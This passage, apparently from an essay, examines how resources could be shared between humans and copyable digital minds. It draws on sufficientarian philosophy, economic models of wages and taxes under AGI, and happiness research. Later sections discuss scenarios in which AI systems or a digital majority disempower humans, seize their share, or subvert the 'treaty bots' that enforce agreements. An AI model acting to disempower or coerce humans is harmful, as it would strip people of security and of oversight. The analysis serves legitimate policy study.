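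The most ambitious level, which has the weakest case, is that "incumbent humanity" should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, "e.g. 10%", with a broad distribution. Bostrom and Shulman do not derive the number. It is close to the 9.1% that equal welfare gives humans in the hypothetical world, but only because of the figures chosen, since other costs of living give 1% and 55%. They also find it very plausible that past generations should get some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation, since carrying out the wishes of the dead may benefit them.

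If total welfare rises in proportion to the resources that super-beneficiaries hold, a utilitarian would count reserving 10% for humans as a loss a thousand times as large as reserving 0.01%. Whether humans should insist on the larger share depends on the disputed claim that 0.01% would give them 90% of the possible benefit. If that claim is right, moving to 10% would gain humans at most about another tenth of the possible benefit, which could hardly justify the loss on grounds of their own welfare. If human gains do not level off, humans would benefit greatly from the larger share, but the compromise is then much worse than Shulman and Bostrom suggest. Someone who argues for the 10% share cannot also rely on the claim that 0.01% is almost as good, unless they want the larger share for a reason other than welfare, such as fairness or security.

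### How a floor becomes a ceiling

The calculations so far assume that everyone already has enough and that the population is fixed. In *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that sufficientarians cannot take the first assumption for granted, even in a rich society with no digital minds.

Widerquist starts from three hypotheses. A society can give every healthy person a sufficient income. It can never protect everyone from illness, accident and crime, even if it spends all it has. Every extra amount it spends will bring some people closer to the threshold or over it. If benefits to people above the threshold count for nothing against the needs of people below it, the society must go on spending until nobody has more than enough. His example is a speed limit. Lowering it by one mile per hour inconveniences drivers slightly and prevents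 a few serious injuries, so sufficientarians must keep lowering it until the roads are perfectly safe, cars have disappeared or the damage to the economy pushes more people below the threshold than the lower limit saves.

Suppose one human in the hypothetical world has a rare illness that leaves her with the equivalent of 9 units, and each 1,000 units spent on medical research raises that by 0.001. Spending the entire surplus on research would bring her to 9.989, still below the threshold, and leave everyone else exactly at it.

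Widerquist considers two ways sufficientarians could avoid this problem. They could apply their principle only to poverty and leave out illness and accidents, but he finds that arbitrary, especially since Crisp's own case against the chocolates involves relief from pain. They could also add a higher threshold above which nothing matters. That threshold would then become the maximum, and all the best-off people would be equal there, which is odd for a theory whose supporters regard inequality among the well off as harmless.

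Knight's weighted view uses crude weights of 101 below the threshold and 1 above it. Using 1,000 units to raise the patient by a thousandth of a unit therefore gains about 0.1 and loses 1,000. A society that used these weights would give her only ordinary care.

Widerquist does not discuss new digital minds. Suppose a digital mind arrives with nothing, and one unit from a human who has plenty would bring it up to the threshold without waste. Any extra weight for those below the threshold, however slight, favours that transfer, and the next one too. *Weighted sufficientarianisms* (2023) replies to Knight with a version of sufficientarianism that has several thresholds and gives weighted priority to benefits just above and just below each of them. More thresholds would not stop the transfers, because a newcomer with nothing would still come before a human with plenty.

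The surplus of 989,000 units would support 989,000 newcomers. Starting from 10,000, the digital population would pass that number on its seventh doubling, so if it doubled every day, the surplus would last less than a week. The 100 humans would then have 10 units each and no prospect of more. Copying can use up a surplus at full efficiency and about as fast as the hardware allows, whereas illness uses it up slowly and with diminishing returns.

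### When there is no longer enough for all

Suppose another 1,000 digital minds arrive after the surplus has gone, bringing their number to 1,000,000. Together with the 100 humans, they need 1,001,000 units, but only 1,000,000 are available.

Cato and Chung distinguish two kinds of sufficientarian rule that give different results here. A headcount rule, which maximises the number of individuals who have enough, would give every digital mind its unit and leave the humans with nothing. Under that allocation 1,000,000 individuals have enough, compared with 999,100 if the humans kept their floor. Prospect utilitarianism also maximises the number who have enough, so in this shortage it too would leave the humans with nothing.

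A shortfall rule instead measures how far people are below the threshold. If it also gave absolute priority to whoever was furthest below, in proportion to their needs, everybody would have 99.9% of enough. That would be humane if the threshold is a comfortable life, because nobody would notice the difference, but absurd if it is the minimum for survival, because everyone would die. Cato and Chung call situations of the second kind lifeboat cases. Their argument rests on the premise that saving some people is better than letting all die, though according to a footnote, Cato disagrees and thinks an equal division that leaves everyone short can be acceptable.

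They also criticise sufficientarians for rankings that jump at the threshold, because nobody can measure well-being exactly and a tiny measurement error should not reverse a moral judgment. In the crowded world just before the last 1,000 arrivals, 999,000 digital minds have exactly 1 unit each and the humans have 10 each. If scientists then found that a digital mind really needs 1.001 units, all 999,000 would fall short at once, by a total of 999 units. A headcount rule would take those 999 units from the 1,000 that the humans hold. A correction of 0.1% would thus take almost everything the humans had, while a similar correction to what humans need would take a few units in total from the digital minds.

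The two kinds of rule also differ on whether the newcomers should exist. With a threshold of 10, Cato and Chung compare a population whose members have 10, 10, 5 and 5 with one whose members have 10 and 5. A headcount rule ranks the larger population higher because two people in it have enough instead of one. A shortfall rule ranks the smaller one higher because its members are 5 units short in total instead of 10. Under the headcount rule, using the surplus to create as many digital minds as possible, each with just enough, is an improvement, and replacing the humans with still more of them is a further improvement. The shortfall rule gives no reason to create anyone, and it gives a reason not to create minds who would have less than enough.

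### Dilution of a basic income

Shulman and Bostrom find the same difficulty with a tax-funded universal basic income, which many people propose for a time when AI has taken over most work. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans, there could be enough of them to exhaust any budget. An equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live, towards the smaller amount a digital mind needs.

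A tax of 101,000 units in the hypothetical world would pay all 10,100 individuals 10 units each, exactly the human floor. After the digital population doubled to 20,000, the same revenue would pay about 5 units each. With 100,000 digital minds it would pay about 1 unit each, which is enough for a digital mind but only a tenth of what a human needs. Raising the tax would postpone the shortfall, but even a 100% tax could not pay 10 units each to more than 100,000 individuals.

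As an alternative, Shulman and Bostrom consider paying out money where it does the most good. They expect this to favour digital minds even more strongly, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might sustain a digital mind for a year. They conclude that a society might need to limit digital reproduction and also treat humans more favourably.

The critique for Arb Research replies that unequal payments need not be unfair. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people think that this wrongs everyone else. By the same reasoning, a government could pay each human 10 units and each digital mind 1. This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, and in the hypothetical world these payments would keep humans at their floor until there were 999,000 digital minds, about ten times as many as equal payments could support. But a population that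 keeps doubling grows tenfold in little more than three doublings, so paying according to need only delays the point at which the money runs out.

### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom defend restrictions on reproduction with a thought experiment in which humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would surely regulate this, since otherwise a few irresponsible people could bankrupt any welfare system. If such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds who can reproduce as quickly. Governments might issue a limited number of permits, or require anyone who creates a new mind to post a bond large enough to meet its needs.

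A permit system that held the digital population at 10,000 would preserve every figure in the table above, but it would prevent minds who might have had good lives from existing. A bond is less restrictive. Suppose that the utilitarian division has given everyone 99 units and that each new digital mind must receive 1 unit from its maker. A digital mind could make 98 copies, leaving itself and each copy with exactly enough, and the digital population could grow to about 990,000. Humans would still have 99 units each, because the copies' units would come from their makers.

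That protection lasts only if nobody recalculates the shares afterwards. Suppose each human started with 909 units under equal welfare, and digital minds then copied themselves until there were about 909,000 of them with 1 unit each. If an egalitarian divided everything again among the new population, everyone would have only about 1.1 times enough, and each human's share would fall from 909 units to 11. A bond therefore secures the floor under any rule, but it secures a human share of the surplus only if new minds have no claim to what humans hold.

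Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. A society could treat resources the same way, so that a copy inherited part of its maker's claim and acquired none against anyone else. Digital copying would then not reduce the humans' 9.1%. But a mind would be poor, through no choice of its own, because its maker had chosen to have many copies, and luck egalitarians would object to that as they object to inherited poverty among humans. Under the substrate principle, the rule would also have to apply to human parents. If the 100 humans grew to about 9,000, their 9.1% would provide just enough for each person.

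## Economic models of a fixed floor amid growth

Humans' share of total resources can shrink even without any copying, because the total can grow. In the hypothetical world, the human floor takes 1,000 of the 1,000,000 units, or 0.1%. If total resources grew by 25% a year, a rate chosen for illustration, they would pass a billion units after 31 years, and the floor's share would fall to about 0.0001%. At 2% a year, roughly the pace of rich countries over the past century, the same decline would take about 350 years.

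Each human would still have 10 units, but after so much growth those units may buy less of the food, warmth and housing that people need.

### What the floor is tied to

Growth doesn't make everything cheaper. JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides, stresses that relative prices are what count. Factories can produce more computers and robots but not more land or raw materials, so goods that depend on these scarce inputs may become more expensive while others become cheaper.

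In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell estimates that about 5% of world income goes to owners of natural resources other than urban land. He thinks this share could stay low for a long time but would presumably rise to 100% if civilisation filled the world with solar panels and robot factories.

Suppose having enough costs each human 10 units of money, with 6 spent on manufactured goods and services and 4 on land and energy, including what goes into food. Thirty-one years later, total output is 1,000 times larger and manufactured goods cost a tenth as much. In a mild case, land and energy cost 50 times as much, so having enough costs about 200 units. In a tight case, the owners of a fixed supply of land and energy receive all income instead of 5% of it. Land and energy prices then rise 20,000-fold, because output is 1,000 times larger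 and the owners' share of income is 20 times larger. Having enough then costs about 80,000 units.

| What the floor is tied to | Mild case | Tight case |
|---|---|---|
| Money | a twentieth of enough | 1/8,000 of enough |
| Average prices | about an eighth | about an eighth |
| The things humans need | exactly enough | exactly enough |
| Land and energy prices | 2.5 times enough | 2.5 times enough |
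| Total output | 50 times enough | about an eighth |

A floor tied to average prices fails because land and energy initially make up only 5% of spending across the whole economy but 40% of a human's spending. A floor tied to any official price index that mostly reflected what digital minds buy would fail for the same reason.

A floor set as a fixed share of total output is very generous in the mild case. It fails in the tight case because land prices grow faster than the economy, so humans could go hungry while still receiving 0.1% of output.

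Only a floor set in goods, or one tied to land and energy, works in both cases. But a floor set in goods moves the risk to whoever pays for it. In the tight case, enough goods for 100 humans cost 8 million units, or 0.8% of total output, which is eight times their share at the start. The payers would be most tempted to break their promise when humans most needed it.

Humans could instead own part of the land and energy. At the start, a claim to 2% of the income from these resources would pay the same 1,000 units as the floor. The payment would then rise with their prices, without anyone having to agree on an index.

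### Wages when machines can do the work

People who could earn a good living would have less need of a floor. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do every task that humans can. They split work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines can do every task up to a limit that rises each year. The economy needs all the tasks, so human work stays scarce and well paid as long as enough tasks remain beyond the limit.

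One of their simulations resembles an earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each period. When that fraction is 1% a year, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year indefinitely. In another simulation, human tasks have a maximum complexity, and machines reach it within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse, while output eventually grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years. The parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.4 and a final wage of 0.5. The wage stays there because no employer will pay a human more than it costs to rent a machine that does the same work.

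Scarce inputs make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add a factor in fixed supply, such as minerals, each new machine adds less to output than the last. People keep building machines until the return only just covers wear and the owner's reward for waiting. With their figures of 10% for wear and 4% for waiting, a machine then earns 0.14, the machine equivalent of a subsistence wage, and a worker earns the same. In their illustration, a tenth of output goes to the fixed factor and machines take over tasks at the slow rate of 1% a year. Even so, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

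The mechanism resembles that of the pre-industrial economy, when land was the bottleneck. Anton Korinek's lecture *The economics of transformative AI* suggests that AI could bring back those conditions by making labour reproducible. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had already modelled humans and machines as two kinds of agent that absorb resources and compete for something nobody can produce, such as land or energy. A digital worker that needs very little of it can survive on a wage too low to keep a human alive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* judges a fall to such wages highly plausible in the long run, though technological progress might keep wages stable or even raise them for a while.

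Wages do not collapse in every version of the model. Korinek and Suh find that if machines also automate research, technology can improve explosively and raise wages. Output in the model then becomes infinite in finite time, which is physically impossible. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of such models, predicts that land or energy will eventually stop this growth. Korinek and Suh also find that wages would keep growing if society reserved enough jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for humans. If most customers were digital minds, this would depend on them wanting human priests or being legally required to hire human judges.

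### Who owns the machines

In Korinek and Suh's main model, a wage collapse makes no one poor because a single representative household earns the wages and owns the machines. Other models separate earning wages from owning machines. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) compares households with different skills and wealth. In one scenario, automation raises total consumption by 18%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less. A tax that stopped automation would support their wages but prevent the growth.

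Trammell explains that ownership has mattered less until now because capital has needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Capital's share of national income in developed countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%. Robots that can use the hammers remove this correction, and he expects capital's share to approach 100%. Incomes would then be at least as unequal as wealth. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is about 0.75 for wealth and 0.42 for income, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

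Trammell adds that inequality would keep growing, because rich people save more and can invest in companies closed to small investors. Nearly everything would end up with those who started out richest, saved most and could commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving. He is writing about human dynasties, but he notes that AI systems may be much easier to commit to a fixed policy than people are, which would favour digital owners.

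A single grant of capital would not secure humans a lasting share of wealth if they saved less than digital minds. Suppose that humans start with 10% of all capital, that everyone earns the same return, and that humans spend 4% of their capital each year while digital minds reinvest everything. After a century, humans would hold about 0.2% of all capital, though they would be much richer than at the start if returns were high. To keep a lasting share, they would have to save at the same rate as digital minds or permanently receive part of each year's output.

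A contributor to the website *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting on Trammell's essay, expects the human share of capital to shrink even faster. Rapid change would create new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know better than humans which were worth owning. The commenter concludes that the human share would by default fall to roughly zero.

Taxes could replace ownership as a source of income. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive the condition under which capital owners receive all national income, and favour a basic income funded by taxes as a remedy. But capital can move to avoid taxes. Trammell calculates that investors who earn 5% a year and put all their earnings in a country with lower taxes need around a decade to have twice as much there as in the old country. If they earn 100%, they need a year. Some capital could also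 move to international waters or space, where no country has jurisdiction.

Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce how much of it there is. But Trammell considers land taxes inadequate because they can't raise more than natural resources earn, about 5% of income. That is a strong objection to relying on them to limit inequality, but a weak one to using them to fund a floor. After 31 years of growth in the hypothetical world, 5% of output would be 50 million units, 50,000 times the original floor. If land became more expensive, the floor would cost more, but the tax would also raise more.

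### A tax that keeps pace with growth

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider an economy close to the one that worries critics of pure sufficientarianism. An AI entity owns all the capital, makes all spending and investment decisions, and uses part of the output for its own purposes. Humans earn nothing and live on a tax on the rest. The government has to tax enough to support people now without slowing the growth of capital so much that future people go without.

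Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing capital to harvesting a growing tree. They assume that human welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption and find that the best tax rate equals the rate at which humans discount the future, commonly about 4% a year. If there are 100 units of capital in the first year and untaxed capital would grow by 20% a year, a 4% tax gives humans 4 units at first. Capital still grows by about 15% a year, so the tax gives them about 4,700 units after fifty years. A 20% tax gives them 20 units at first, but capital shrinks by 4% a year, leaving them 2.6 units after fifty years. If people are less willing to wait for consumption, the best rate is higher, about 11% in one of the paper's examples.

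The best policy in this model is a constant share, and human consumption grows with the economy. But this result follows from the assumption that the government gives no weight to the AI entity's welfare, so the only reason to leave the entity anything is that humans will want to tax it later.

The best tax rate depends heavily on how much weight the entity's goals get. If they count as much as human welfare and the entity is as patient as humans are, the same algebra gives a best rate of about 2%. If they count 100 times as much, as they might if the entity stood for 100 digital minds for every human, the best rate is about 0.04%. Humans still receive an amount that grows with output, because logarithmic welfare makes receiving nothing infinitely bad, but it is a hundredth of what the original model gives them. Economists can calculate how much each tax rate slows growth, but the weights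 have to come from a moral theory.

### A fair part of the gains

Someone can want humans to share in growth even if the human floor is perfectly safe, because they think it fair that everyone gains when the world becomes richer. The models help separate the parts of growth to which this claim might apply. Some growth comes from saving and invention, and the savers and inventors will say those gains are theirs. Some goes to the owners of land, energy and minerals as these become scarce, although no owner made them.

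If everyone, human or digital, had an equal claim to the income from natural resources, the 100 humans would receive about 1% of it. In both the mild and the tight case, this is nearly a quarter more than they need. Equal claims do not favour humans as such, so they are not a form of species privilege. But, like an equal basic income, each share would soon fall below a human's floor if digital minds multiplied.

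This claim covers little of the growth as long as natural resources earn only 5% of income. To claim part of the rest, humans would have to show that inequality itself is unfair, as Temkin believes, or that they contributed to the gains.

### Power to enforce a floor

Even a pure sufficientarian can accept security as a reason for humans to have a share as well as a floor. On this argument, humans need the share to defend the floor, and they could do without it if something else defended the floor equally well.

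In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago argues that citizens' bargaining power comes from their votes and economic output, which sometimes let them force a state to raise their standard of living even when this is costly. Full automation removes their economic output. The *Gradual Disempowerment* contributor adds in the comment that states have also depended on humans as administrators, soldiers and police, and have had to fear revolts. The commenter expects this dependence to fall at roughly the same time as labour's share of income. Elections might continue, but voters would have little else to bargain with.

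Bostrom and Shulman describe the same danger between societies. A society with access to unclaimed resources, especially in space, could quickly outgrow one without it and eventually leave it powerless in a conflict. They think a race to grow to overwhelming dominance may be more likely than an immediate attack, which would bring heavy losses. Once one side is dominant, coercion may be easy and more attractive. Humans with a comfortable floor on Earth could therefore be safe for decades and then lose that safety without any change in their own circumstances. Nearly all future resources, even within the Solar System, are in space, so borders and property rights on Earth offer little protection.

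Trammell is more hopeful. He suggests that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that ordinary people might keep enough of that ability to demand a say. The commenter replies that biological weapons mostly endanger humans, so they would threaten a state less as it relied more on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer humans, or to confine them.

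The security argument supports only some kinds of share. An allowance equal to a tenth of world output gives humans little independent power if digital minds can stop paying it. Control over power stations, computers and a defensive force might protect them even if these assets were worth much less. A larger share also gives digital minds more to gain by seizing it, so it makes humans safer only if it deters attack more than it encourages it. After 31 years of growth, seizing a floor of 1,000 units would make the digital majority richer by one part in a million, while seizing a 10% share would make it richer by a ninth.

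### Rich without power

Some writers think that humans could live very well with a vanishing share of resources and no political power. Energy use illustrates why. The average American uses roughly 10,000 watts, counting industry and transport. Supplying eight billion people at that rate would take about 0.05% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or one part in five trillion of everything the Sun emits. A civilisation that collected most of the Sun's energy could supply this and have almost as much left for other uses.

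*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, develops the argument by comparing humans with animals. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers get something useful from them, and species often die out because saving them takes a lot of resources. Advanced AI systems would have no use for humans and so no reason to exploit them, and keeping them would take few resources. The essay therefore concludes that humans would probably survive in comfort, but permanently without power, if AI systems had even slight goodwill towards them, which training on human writing might instil.

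One commenter doubts that AI systems would spare humans just because doing so would take few resources. Leaving Earth its sunlight might take as small a share of an AI civilisation's resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, but billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants them. Someone replied that billionaires get far more requests than they could meet, while humanity would be a single, conspicuous case. Another commenter calls the balance fragile, because AI systems would let humans die out if they valued them slightly less and would share power with them if they valued them slightly more.

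Even if the goodwill lasts, the essay allows that humans could lose something. With so little matter and energy, no human could grow into a mind as capable as the strongest AI systems. In the very distant future, when resources run out everywhere, a small allotment would also limit how long people and their civilisation could last. Whether these losses would leave people with less than enough depends on how high the threshold for enough is.

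Institutions might be more reliable than goodwill. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people could build "treaty bots", AI systems that permanently enforce an agreement. Exact copies of minds committed to minority rights would not drift from that purpose as human officials might, but Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technique could make tyranny permanent.

The weaker party also needs a reason to trust the bot. If both sides build it together, the stronger side may hide a flaw that the weaker side can't detect. The weaker side avoids that risk if it designs the bot and the stronger side inspects it, but then the weaker side must be able to design a capable enough bot. Either method would be easier for humans before digital minds far surpass them, which is a reason to settle enforcement early, even if the division of the surplus can wait.

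The bots would need resources too. If their budget were fixed, it would shrink relative to a growing economy, as would the share of the humans they protected. A majority a thousand times richer than when it signed the agreement might then be able to overpower or corrupt the bots. Their budget would probably have to rise with total output, even if humans wanted nothing beyond a fixed floor.

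## Studies of relative position among people who have enough

If the treaty holds, every human could have a secure and comfortable life while digital minds own thousands of times as much. Economists and psychologists have long studied whether people who have enough are worse off because others have more. Their subjects compared themselves with other people, so the results are weaker evidence about humans living among digital minds.

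### Surveys, neighbours and tax records

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one, the respondent earns $50,000 a year and everyone else earns $25,000. In the other, the respondent earns $100,000 and everyone else earns $200,000. Prices are the same in both, so the respondent could buy twice as much in the second. According to Harvard Magazine, 257 staff, faculty and students at a school of public health answered 12 questions of this kind, and 48% preferred the lower income with the higher rank.

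Either salary was enough for a decent life in the 1990s, so almost half of these respondents cared about rank even when they had enough. However, they were only giving up imaginary money. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* objects that answers to such surveys depend on how the questions are set up and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income. For example, many migrants leave a middling position in a poor country for a low one in a rich country.

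How much people care about rank also depends on the good. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a 2007 survey of a random sample of Swedes, by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, in which people cared a great deal about how their incomes and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure and car safety compared. A floor could therefore protect the value of free time and safety better than the value of a car.

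Studies of happiness don't rely on hypothetical choices. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) matched interviews conducted with American couples between 1987 and 1994 to average earnings where they lived. World Database of Happiness' *Luttmer (2005)* puts the sample at 8,944 people, who rated their happiness from one to seven. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equally large cut in a person's own income. Taken literally, this means that raising everyone's earnings equally would make nobody happier.

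Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham dispute part of this in *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016). They used Gallup data on Americans' well-being and health, and distinguished four ways other people's income can matter: it pays for public goods, raises the cost of living, changes what people expect to earn later, and affects them directly through comparison or altruism. Well-being tended to be higher among people with rich neighbors in their ZIP code, and lower among those with rich people elsewhere in their metropolitan area. Perhaps rich people nearby pay for good schools, while those further away mostly raise rents. Digital minds could have both effects on humans even if no human envied them.

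In 2001 Norway's tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could look up anyone else's income. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) analysed surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the change widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Norway has one of the world's most generous welfare states, so its population is fairly close to one with a secure floor. But the wider gap doesn't show that poorer people became less happy, since richer people may have enjoyed learning how well they were doing.

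### Inequality and rank

The largest review of the evidence seems to contradict these studies. Nicolas Sommet and four colleagues published it in *Nature* in November 2025, and Conversable Economist's *economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026) describes it. This meta-analysis statistically pooled 168 studies covering about 11.4 million people, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*. People in more unequal areas did not report lower well-being. Inequality at first seemed to go with worse mental health, but the link disappeared once the researchers corrected for journals' preference for publishing striking results.

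The abstract, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, also reports that 80% of the studies had a high risk of bias and that inequality was associated with worse mental health in low-income samples. Frankfurt would probably welcome the low-income result, because the link appears among people who may have too little.

The conflict disappears if people care about their rank and not about the size of the gaps. Making the rich twice as rich increases inequality without changing anyone's rank. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, tested this explanation with Gallup surveys of over 90,000 people in 109 countries. If it is right, somebody who earns $20,000 feels the same whether two other people earn $30,000 and $40,000 or $40,000 and $50,000. In 80% of the countries, well-being was more closely related to rank than to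 absolute income or to how much more other people earned.

In a pooled analysis, moving from the bottom to the top of the national income distribution was associated with a rise of 0.97 points on a ten-point scale of life evaluation. Absolute income made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for rank. This correlation with rank disappeared when they adjusted incomes for household size. The researchers suggest that people compare the incomes they can see and talk about, which few people adjust for household size.

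Other evidence suggests that rank matters less as people become richer, the opposite of what the economist Fred Hirsch predicted in the 1970s. *On relative income and life satisfaction*, which covers 101 countries, found that life satisfaction depends less on relative income and more on absolute income in rich countries than in poor ones. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues disagree about absolute income, but they also found that rank has a larger effect in poorer countries. This helps the case for a guaranteed floor, though neither study found that concern with rank disappears.

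Rich digital minds would widen the gaps and also add new individuals above every human. To show how much this could matter, the table applies the figure of 0.97 points to the median human in the hypothetical world of 100 humans and 10,000 digital minds. That person's rank among humans is 0.5 on a scale from zero to one.

| Who is in the comparison | Median human's rank | Implied change in life evaluation |
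|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.5 | none |
| Everyone, with digital minds all richer | 0.005 | down 0.48 |
| Everyone, with digital minds all slightly poorer | 0.995 | up 0.48 |

The same analysis links a college degree to a rise of 0.49 points, so a fall of 0.48 would be substantial. The richest human would lose almost twice as much, and the poorest would lose nothing, because they were already at the bottom. This calculation extends a correlation among humans far beyond the conditions in which anyone has observed it, but it shows what the rank account implies.

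This implies that a modest human share would not help. Under the floor rule, each human has 10 units and each digital mind has 99.9, so raising humans to 50 would quintuple their share without changing their rank. Under prospect utilitarianism, each human has 107.9 units and each digital mind has 98.9, a small lead that would put every human above every digital mind. Because humans are so few, this would lower each digital mind's rank by at most about one percentage point. The lead would also be hard to keep, since any digital mind that saved a little more could overtake them.

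### Would humans compare themselves with digital minds?

Humans could lose half a point or nothing, depending on whom they compare themselves with. *Relative income and its relationship with mental health in UK employees*, a review of British research, mentions a study that found stronger effects when people compared themselves with similar individuals. Luttmer found a stronger effect among people who often socialised with their neighbours. People who seldom meet digital minds, and don't share their needs or careers, might be no more likely to compare themselves with one than with an insurance company. Companies and pension funds already own far more than any ordinary person, and few people seem to feel outranked by them.

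The digital minds that humans know best, such as companions, tutors and assistants, may also be poor, while the rich ones run factories in orbit. Humans could then outrank the digital minds they live among and only read about the higher-ranking ones.

Other cases suggest that the barrier would not last. If someone's cousin uploaded her mind, invested well and lived at a hundred times human speed, her relatives would be unlikely to stop comparing themselves with her. If digital minds bought houses on the same streets, ran for the same offices or competed for the same friends, people would notice them much as they notice other neighbours. A public register of who owned what, like the Norwegian one, could have the same effect without any contact.

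Players of competitive games have reacted to superior machines in different ways. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet people still play chess and follow championships between humans. Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, explaining that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. The difference may be that most players want to be good among their friends, while he wanted to be the best there was. If so, rank among humans would protect most people but help least those whose lives depend on being first. These examples concern skill, however, and living beside a rich machine may feel very different from losing at Go to one that owns nothing.

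Digital minds might also compare themselves with others, but nobody knows whether they would do it as humans do. Developers could perhaps decide whether rank mattered to these minds at all.

### Experiments on choosing a floor

Besides asking how people feel about their rank, researchers have studied the rules people choose when they don't know what their rank will be. In experiments described in *Choosing Justice* (1992), the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups of students to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. The groups could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. Each member's payment then depended on the chosen principle and on a random draw that assigned places in the distribution.

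Most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a floor, whose level they set themselves. Few wanted to limit the gap between incomes, and hardly any wanted to maximise the lowest income, the rule associated with John Rawls.

The groups did not quite endorse pure sufficientarianism. Suppose three people can have incomes of 10, 10 and 100, or of 20, 20 and 50, and the floor is 10. The groups' principle selects the first distribution because its average is 40 instead of 30. A pure sufficientarian whose threshold is 10 would be indifferent between them. The groups therefore had a principle for distributing the surplus, which the negative thesis rules out.

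In a world shared with digital minds, their principle would be harder on humans than indifference would be, because it would send resources to whoever could make total income grow fastest. That would probably be digital minds, and humans would keep only the floor. The principle would also discourage digital minds from making large numbers of poor copies, because those copies would lower the average.

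But the students had a reason to like a high average that a human minority would not have. Each of them might draw the top income, so the average was what they could expect to receive, and the floor protected them against a bad draw. Humans who know they are human have no chance of drawing a digital mind's income. For them, maximising the average above a floor means giving up income for gains that only digital minds can receive.

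One could imagine people choosing without knowing which kind of mind they would be. In the hypothetical world, they would each have about a 1% chance of being human, so they would probably want a floor in case they were, and care mostly about life as a digital mind. Anyone who accepts the principle of substrate non-discrimination has some reason to find this way of choosing fair, at least for minds that match humans in function and experience. The experiments can't show what people would choose this way, because the participants knew that everybody in the group was human.

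Participants in the experiments were also choosing among incomes that differed by small factors, and none of them had to live for fifty years under the member who drew the top income. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of how people want to share out money than of what they would accept from those who will hold power over them.

Participants who see more of the distribution seem to care about the top as well. Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020), in *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, asked online workers to choose between pairs of income distributions, each with seven or more people and incomes resembling those in the United States. They favoured distributions that gave the poorest person more but paid little attention to the other low incomes, which fits a concern for a floor. They also tended to favour distributions that gave the richest person less, which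 is hard to reconcile with the negative thesis.

### Envy and positional goods

Feeling worse beside rich digital minds would not by itself entitle humans to more as a matter of justice. *Freedom from Duress* holds that dissatisfaction or envy is neither sufficient nor necessary for a claim of justice. Such a claim places a duty on other people, so both sides must be able to accept the reason for it as relevant. Everyone can accept illness or exclusion from politics as a relevant reason, but not everyone can accept a wish that somebody else had less.

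Digital minds strengthen this argument. Suppose a developer trained a mind to suffer terribly whenever anyone owned more than it did. If envy established a claim, this mind would have the strongest claim to the surplus, and developers could produce as many such minds as they liked. Humans who would refuse to give these minds the surplus cannot consistently demand a share of the galaxy because of their own envy. The suffering would still be bad, and a utilitarian would count it, but relieving it might take fewer resources than handing over star systems.

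Some losses of rank have practical effects as well as emotional ones. A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. If only some schools are good and houses near them are expensive, a family that can afford only an average house gets an average school, however large the house is. When other families spend more on housing, this one must also spend more or accept a worse school.

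The economist Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that many positional externalities meet John Stuart Mill's test, which allows society to restrict conduct only when it harms others. He says they impose "large and tangible economic costs" on people who are poorly placed to avoid them. He proposes a remedy modelled on pollution charges, which make polluters pay for the harm they cause.

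Legal representation might be the clearest positional good in a world of digital minds. If the floor guarantees each human a competent lawyer, but a digital opponent can spend a thousand times as much on legal reasoning, the human may lose every case despite receiving everything the law guaranteed. Computer security, political persuasion and bidding for land near cities work similarly. Food is different because a meal is just as nourishing when a neighbour eats far more, provided that the neighbour's consumption doesn't raise the price of food.

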